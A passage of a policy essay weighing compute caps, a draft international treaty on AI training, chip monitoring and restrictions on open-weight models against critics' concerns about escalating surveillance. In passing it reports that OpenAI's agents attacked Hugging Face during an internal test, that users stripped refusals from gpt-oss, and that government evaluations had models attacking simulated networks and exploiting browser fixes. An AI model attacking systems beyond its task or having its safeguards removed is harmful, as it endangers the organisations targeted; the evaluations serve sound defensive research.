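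A cap also seems to affect very few people. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and only a few companies can afford them. The specialised chips they need come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that governments could use this hardware to monitor developers, steer resources towards safer work and enforce prohibitions.

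A student with a laptop is far below any proposed cap. That limit on the restrictions is secure only while dangerous models need a great deal of compute, and the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling.

### Duties and prohibitions

Lawmakers have so far used training compute mainly to decide which developers owe certain duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law limits how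 much compute a developer may use to train a model.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of what the largest runs now use (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

A badly set compute threshold does much less damage in a law that imposes duties than in a ban. A company whose harmless model is slightly over the European threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and it can try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A ban at the same threshold would stop the company from building the harmless model, and the dangerous one would be legal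 until someone changed the threshold.

The two kinds of threshold also have to change in opposite directions over time. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a duty that starts at 10^25 FLOP applies to more models every year, and a legislature that wants to cover only the frontier will eventually have to raise the threshold. A cap is supposed to prevent anyone from producing a particular capability, so the government has to lower it as that capability takes less compute to produce.

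### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Suppose 10^24 FLOP is just enough today to train a model with some dangerous ability, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years, the same ability needs 10^24 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so a cap has to fall 27-fold just to keep blocking it. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a cap that starts at C must fall to C / g^t after t years.

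Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which is roughly what Anson Ho and colleagues found in a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as the compute needed halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly gains of about four- to eightfold. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), now guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports about 1.6-fold, but this counts only improvements at a fixed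 model size and with fixed data.

The broader estimates are the relevant ones for a cap, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when a developer reaches it through better data. But these estimates are uncertain, because companies often don't disclose their training compute, and some train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure capability. Ho concedes that the 2024 study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

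The table shows how much depends on the rate. Its unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform around 5 × 10^23 operations in a year of training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10^24 FLOP must become after three years | Years until 16 H100s could train, within a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today | Years until one H100 could |
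|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^23 | 11 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

These figures assume that chips stay the same, that research continues at its past pace, and that a small cluster benefits from better methods as much as a large one does.

### Whether small training runs share the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that last assumption. The 2024 study had implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed a small model's modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after they added other researchers'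 estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

Much of the missing efficiency seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began around 2017. LSTMs are an older type of neural network, and transformers are the design behind today's chatbots. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute that developers were using in 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers who compared each year's models with an old LSTM saw what looked like a steady flow of new ideas, when a large part of the improvement came from a single idea whose advantage grew as companies spent more on compute.

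This helps the case for a cap, since people with little compute gain less from progress than the headline figures suggest. But the experiments with small gains used around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, at least a million times less than the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. At about 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues still estimate a gain of 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a cap would have to fall about ninefold in three years, instead of 27-fold.

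Even that figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacked the data to test in detail whether gains depend on scale. Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress, including data from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute. Distillation suits somebody with few chips, and a cap on new training would leave all of today's models available as teachers.

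But the finding also supports the case for caps. If efficiency improves largely because companies train ever bigger models, a law that stops models from growing should also slow the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on compute could have this effect, partly because researchers may not notice an idea whose benefits appear only at large scale. Past rates of improvement would then overstate how fast a cap weakens. Nobody can say by how much, because no government has tried such a cap.

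### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, while people keep using existing AI. The treaty's rules on training have three levels.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over code and data for review, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
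| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model would have a lower maximum of 10^23 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods, to leave a buffer. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

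The treaty would also cover hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with their locations and any available serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property, and those with small clusters could use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

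Scher and colleagues give several reasons for drawing the line at 16. Very few individuals own that many H100s, and a cluster of that size would take two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. They also say that lower limits would be increasingly infeasible to enforce, because inspectors can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but may find it quite difficult below 100. They add that the limit might have to fall to 8. In the terms of *Lopez*, this is a limit but only partly a limiting principle, because it depends partly on what inspectors can find, and better detection would weaken one of the reasons for stopping there.

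Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to verify what the registered chips were doing. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If the United States and China both agreed, inspectors could also visit a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 visits a year in any one country. If a country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, members could impose sanctions, then turn to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

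The rules allow restrictions to be tightened quickly. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster size and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either country can veto the change, as well as the body's other decisions.

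That veto is a serious obstacle to endless tightening, since either of the two rival powers can block a stricter rule alone. But it protects governments better than individuals. A researcher whose subject becomes forbidden can ask the technical body to reconsider, but the draft provides no court to appeal to. Once a stricter rule is permanent, either power can also block attempts to relax it.

### Limits on research

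If efficiency triples every year, the cluster limit has to shrink along with the cap. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and roughly half a chip after three. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anybody could monitor those computers, and say that trying would certainly not be "morally desirable".

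The treaty would therefore restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered clusters, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where people who used to work on restricted topics are now employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

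So Scher and colleagues have a principled reason to leave home computers alone, but they can keep that limit only by restricting what people may find out. They call this unfortunate and argue that it would affect few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a rule against teaching a subject also affects students who have never trained a model. In the United States, courts would apply the strict test for prior restraints to a ban on publication.

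The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, thinks such research is much harder to restrain than chips are. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points out that chips depend on rare machines, large buildings and a lot of electricity, while a better algorithm needs little that an inspector could see. If a leading developer paused and the compute required to match its systems halved every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the developer's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

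Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement inside one country, since governments already ban some research on biological and chemical weapons. Enforcement between rival countries is harder. The United States might be satisfied that China was building no new data centres and still not know whether a secret team was improving its algorithms. Carlsmith writes that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no such projects existed anywhere would be "much scarier" than anything needed to monitor chips.

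It may be possible to slow research without policing ideas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, recommends limiting how much computing power AI companies can use for their own research. Researchers at the frontier need many chips to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor the chips instead of the researchers. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum compute shares would have a similar effect. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest improvements show their value only at large scale, such a limit could be quite effective. It would do little against a small team looking for an approach that needs hardly any compute, which is one of the cases that worry Scher and colleagues.

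### From data centres to people

Critics of compute caps expect a government that starts by regulating data centres to move on to smaller clusters, then research, and finally anyone with a computer. Peter Barnett, who supports restrictions and helped draft the MIRI treaty, describes much the same sequence in *The Closing Window* (2026), where he sets out the developments that could make a cap ineffective and the further controls governments might then need.

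| Development | Further controls | Who is newly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models need less compute than the cap allows | A lower cap | Smaller companies and universities |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small clusters | A lower limit on cluster size, or checks by internet providers for suspicious traffic | Owners of small clusters, and internet users |
| Research keeps reducing the compute needed | Restrictions on research, with regular interviews | AI researchers |
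| Somebody trains a dangerous model despite the cap | Monitoring of any hardware that can run it | Owners of a few chips |

The last step is large. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

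Barnett treats the sequence as a reason to act early. In his view, governments can restrict AI while giving up relatively little as long as dangerous models still need huge data centres, but if they wait, they will need more intrusive measures or find that nothing works. This is the lead-time argument plus the claim that early restrictions prevent harsher ones. That claim is plausible for hardware, which is much easier to track before it spreads. It is weaker for research, because Barnett also says that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Acting early would therefore avoid the measures in the bottom row of the table, but probably not those in the row above it.

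Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes where such a sequence could end. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but one could be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If physicists had discovered that anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, millions of people would have had the means to do so, and some would have used it. The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger means of preventing it. For bombs that anyone could build, these would include policing thorough enough to stop almost any individual in time. Bostrom's example is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear. He claims only that nobody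 should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

An AI model that could kill millions, and that anybody could train on a home computer, would be a black ball of this kind. If nothing else could stop it, the reason for inspecting the first data centre would also justify the freedom tag. This is the most serious objection to compute caps, because the same reason supports every step in between. Facts about the world could still interrupt the sequence. The compute needed for a dangerous model might stop falling well before it reaches the level of a home computer, or society might by then have good enough defences, but proponents of a cap cannot promise either.

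The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group led by Milton Mueller at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gets to surveillance by a shorter route. In June 2026 Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. IGP replied that rival governments would not trust one another enough to stop, would not open their systems to inspection, and could not force a large country to comply. If a pause did work, IGP added, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". (ICT stands for information and communications technology.)

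IGP's prediction about ordinary technology is too broad as a description of the MIRI treaty, under which nobody would monitor phones, laptops or ordinary office servers. But it is already partly true of the draft, before any tightening. Members could sell advanced non-AI chips to countries outside the coalition only with authorisation and tracking, and the definition of "advanced" is wide enough to include the processors in modern phones.

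Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers. They answer that carrying on as now is riskier, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. Someone who doubts either will expect the restrictions to prevent much less tyranny, though governments would still gain the new powers.

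### What monitoring chips reveals

Another reply is that monitoring chips is not the same as monitoring people. Congress has been considering a modest form of chip monitoring in the Chip Security Act. American export controls forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anybody has diverted them, which could be inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chip that reveal its location.

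In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this and notes that Nvidia has not confirmed it.

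The reply is right to the extent that a location signal shows where a chip is without revealing who is using it or what for. But a location check can't enforce a compute cap, because a chip in its permitted location may still be training a forbidden model. Inspectors would also need to know something about what the chip was doing, which brings back the privacy problem that thedavidsj could not solve.

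Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about the narrower task of telling training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could limit the speed of the cables without reading anybody's data. More secure monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop. Methods like these would keep a training cap fairly impersonal, but they would no longer be enough once a dangerous model existed, because inspectors would then need to know which model people were running or what they were asking it to do.

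The bill has also been under pressure to become both stricter and looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers could prepare for its "periodic" inspections, and wants them to be random or at very short notice. Critics predict this kind of demand. But Rehman notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gave officials more time to act than the original had, and suspects that the industry lobbied for the delay. Restrictions evidently do not tighten automatically, at least while the companies that would bear the cost are rich and well organised.

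### How long a cap has to last

Carlsmith replies to the critics that a cap may not need to last very long. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly longer, if the limits became stricter over time. Difficulties with algorithms might make a pause of several decades impossible, but the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research. A government that accepted this would use the time it had and plan for the cap to fail, and would have no need to move towards policing ideas.

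Barnett's warning that restraint might last only a few months without limits on research sounds incompatible with this, but both could be right under different assumptions. Let M be the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model today, divided by the amount that somebody could use without being noticed. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a cap with no research limits lasts about

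ln(M) / ln(g) years.

A 200-fold margin, as in the earlier table, lasts nearly five years at threefold annual gains and a little over two at tenfold. A tenfold margin lasts about seven months at 60-fold gains. Smuggling reduces the margin, and AI systems that do AI research could speed up the gains. A cap on large training runs might slow them, if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale.

A legislature could give critics the fixed stopping point they ask for by promising never to require registration of clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, and never to restrict research. On the middle assumptions, the cap would then stop protecting anyone within two to five years. Carlsmith could probably accept such a promise, but Scher and colleagues could not, because they think the world may need decades to make superintelligence safe.

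## Restrictions on open-weight models

A restriction on publishing weights can fail in a day, whereas a compute cap weakens over years as training gets cheaper. Once a model's weights are released, no later rule can bring it back under control. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people with copies can pass them on or retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot see what they use it for.

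A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but no government order can switch off a model everywhere once its weights are published. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

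The lead-time argument is therefore strongest here. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Passing laws faster would not solve this, because a restriction on weights has to come before their release, which may happen long before any disaster.

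Governments keep some control over a model for a while after its weights are published. The largest models usually run in commercial data centres, and a government can pressure the owners to take them down. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

A regulator can lift a ban on releasing a model's weights later, but cannot recall the weights once they are released. This is a reason to wait when in doubt. But it applies to every open model, including one that only translates recipes, so irreversibility alone would justify banning them all. Proponents of restrictions also need a way to tell which releases are worth stopping.

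### The marginal-risk test

The usual proposal is to look at marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues, a group that included Narayanan, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom, and how.
2. Measure what attackers can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.
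3. Account for the defences that already exist.
4. Estimate, with evidence, what the release would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

What attackers can already do sets a real limit on which restrictions are justified. The reason for restricting a model is that its release would make people less safe, and that reason is missing if attackers can already do everything the model would help them do.

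Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams. Most of the studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because society had already coped with earlier tools for this. For several other kinds of misuse, they found only that the evidence was weak, not that the models were safe. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing alternatives.

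### The case of Kimi K3

Cyberattacks are now an exception, because two governments have published comparisons. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

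An evaluation of Kimi K3 examined the threat from an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and directs an AI agent to take over the rest. The test simulated a network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. How much this adds to the threat depends on what the model is compared with.

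| Compared with | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for this | Six more steps on average (17 instead of 11), and one complete attack |
| The strongest closed models with their safeguards off | Nothing, since they average 28.5 steps and the best two finish in six or seven attempts out of ten |
| The same closed models as customers get them | A weaker model, but one whose safeguards did not stop it from attacking |
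| No AI at all | An occasional complete attack without 20 hours of an expert's time |

The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the agent for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but this is not evidence that it could break into a well-defended system such as a bank's. In a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models achieved in about half the tasks.

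Price matters too. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long run at the simulated attack cost $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help only if the model doesn't get stuck at the same step every time.

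The lead-time argument requires evidence before a model's release, and the assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before its weights did. But neither government had any authority over what a Chinese company published.

### From monitoring to exemption

In its 2024 *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the US agency NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them while preparing to act, or accept or promote them. It chose monitoring because it found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to develop indicators and thresholds of risk, measure how long open models took to match closed ones, and keep the option of restricting some open models later.

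The government still does some of the monitoring, since CAISI regularly tests Chinese open models. The main system of review is a newer voluntary framework for checking advanced models for cybersecurity risks, which the White House drew up after an executive order in June 2026. But people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it would exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had urged policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

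Open models became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, yet American policy became friendlier to them. This is some evidence against the prediction that restrictions keep growing as AI improves. Policymakers evidently gave more weight to competition with China than to the argument that releasing a model's weights can't be undone.

The exemption is odd if the concern is lead time, because it puts models that a company can withdraw under more scrutiny than models it cannot. It makes more sense if the government is judging marginal risk against the most capable closed models, which open models have not matched. The main difficulty with the marginal-risk test is deciding whether that is the right comparison.

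### Choosing the baseline

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open model in years. Before the release, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Users have since made hundreds of versions with the refusals removed.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that leading Chinese open models scored about the same. Compared with those models, the release of gpt-oss seems to add almost no risk. But the best models on the test also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the results are much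 less reassuring when the comparison is with a world without AI.

Vredenburgh's point that small risks add up under case-by-case licensing also applies to comparing each model with the last one. Let R₀ be the risk before any of the models existed and Rₙ the risk after the nth release. A regulator who asks only what the newest model adds examines each increase, Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, but never the total of these increases, Rₙ − R₀.

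A rule that permits open releases can lack a stopping point, which is critics' usual complaint about restrictions. Suppose a law permits any open release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If ten developers each publish two models in a year, and each model adds 0.09 points, all twenty pass and the chance rises by 1.8 points. A developer can also split a large increase across several releases, as the forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out. A model that adds 0.3 points would fail, but three successive versions that add 0.1 each would pass. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases against earlier ones "a slippery slope".

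The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before comparing models. In the example, the law might allow a total of 0.5 points above R₀. The first five models would then pass, and the sixth would fail because it would bring the total to 0.54.

Someone still has to choose the baseline, R₀. It could be the risk with 2023 technology or with every model now available, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. An earlier date allows fewer releases. The choice also affects who bears the burden, because the sixth developer in the example has done only what the first five did.

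A more basic problem is that the fixed baseline measures how much danger has accumulated, while the moving one measures what a refusal would achieve. Once the first five models are public, refusing the sixth prevents only 0.09 points of risk. If the sixth is no better than a model anyone can already download, refusing it prevents nothing. But if regulators use only the moving baseline, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everybody else. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company weakening its safeguards could lead many others to weaken theirs at the same time, if their policies allow it when a rival has done so.

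The obvious compromise is to set a fixed ceiling on total risk and apply a marginal test to each refusal to allow a release. This works best before the ceiling is reached, while refusals still prevent something. After that, every model that would take the risk above the ceiling has to stay closed, and the restriction continues unless the risk falls. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so ending the restriction would depend on how well society prepares.

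*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes an easier measure, which is how an open model compares with the most capable closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive checks. Regulators can measure that gap fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an open model is. If today's most capable closed models are dangerous, an open model that matches them in six months will be dangerous too, even if closed models have improved by then.

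### How far nonproliferation would have to reach

Nonproliferation means reducing risk by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation could delay the spread of AI capabilities by at most a few months, because open models are close behind closed ones.

Later measurements mostly support the claim that open models trail by months, though sometimes by more than a few. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months in general capability since January. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For cyberattacks, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI found six to seven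 months in October. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

AISI warns that open models might take longer to catch up with the latest closed models than they did with earlier ones. Two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever observed.

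Permanently keeping a capability from attackers would require more than a national ban on open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument and later events suggest three extensions to the ban.

- **Foreign developers.** The day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available without borders, as Lawfare reported. Attackers would simply use models like this one.
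- **Paid access.** Someone who cannot download a capable model may be able to rent one over the internet, so the government would have to control who may buy access. The June order did this to two models.
- **Research.** The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and new developers can use them. Governments would end up controlling which research people may share, and perhaps, as Kapoor and Narayanan ask when they demand a line, where researchers may move.

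The sequence convincingly describes what permanent nonproliferation would require. That doesn't mean governments will carry it out, since they can also give up, as the United States largely has on open weights. Proponents can also ask for a weaker restriction. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a government might try to lengthen it by making developers wait, say, six months before publishing their strongest weights.

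Such a delay would have a natural limit, but at present it would achieve little if only one country imposed it. The top open models in these rankings are Chinese, so an American delay would protect people only from an American model more dangerous than anything already available from China. To gain more time than that, the United States would need China's agreement. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that they cannot recover weights a developer has already published.

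### Howard's warning about power

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a different objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), when licensing was the main proposal. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can build a computer that blackmailers can't use. He concluded that a government that insists on safety will let most people use AI only through a narrow service, and that those with the full model, including the company's staff and anyone who steals a copy, will have far more power than everyone else.

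Howard then argues that strict licensing is unnecessary if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society. If it does become that powerful, licensing gives the power to a few companies and officials, and ambitious people will do whatever it takes to join them. The restrictions are therefore most dangerous in the case they are meant for. Howard also expects that enforcement would have to reach personal computers, because people could combine them over the internet to train a model. Howard proposes that governments instead regulate harmful uses and require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

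The events of June 2026 support part of this, since one official letter was enough to deprive customers around the world of two leading models. A regulator sees the power to withdraw a model as a safety feature, but that power is a risk to a hospital or foreign government that relies on the model. AISI therefore lists as one benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or discontinue them.

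Other parts of Howard's argument have held up less well. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm until somebody uses them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had access to that version, so a rule that applied only to released products would have taken effect too late. Howard also believed there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, which few people who have followed AI over the past year would rely on now.

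Open weights also equalise power less than Howard hoped. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, and the companies at the frontier keep a lead of several months whatever others publish. Restricting a few very dangerous models would keep most of the benefits of openness. But this reply depends on the restriction staying narrow, and under a fixed ceiling on risk, the restriction would cover more models every year unless defences improved.

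### Whether defences can keep up

Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, or making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. To defend against cyberattacks, they recommend paying experts to find flaws and giving schools, hospitals and power grids the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already have. To defend against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and would still work if a breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train. Nonproliferation would then fail, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on it alone.

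Kapoor and Narayanan have a good precedent in software that finds security flaws far faster than people can, which has been freely available for years. It became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

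Open models can help defenders in the same way. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

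An experiment that Epoch AI published in October supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and that code contains the information needed to attack versions without the fix. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Software makers can respond without restricting anyone by releasing updates sooner, but every user then has to install them, which is easy for a browser that updates itself and much harder for old hospital equipment.

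The argument for acting early also applies to resilience, since hospitals may need years to replace vulnerable systems and open models may match today's closed ones within months. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that work on resilience should start now. They also concede that governments have done little so far, because resilience requires legislatures to spend money and many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies requires only a signed order.

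Delaying the publication of weights and investing in defences are therefore more useful together than either is alone. The delay gives hospitals extra months to replace their old systems, but they also need the money to do so. A hospital without that money will be about as vulnerable after a six-month delay as it was before.

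## Pauses and the conditions for ending them

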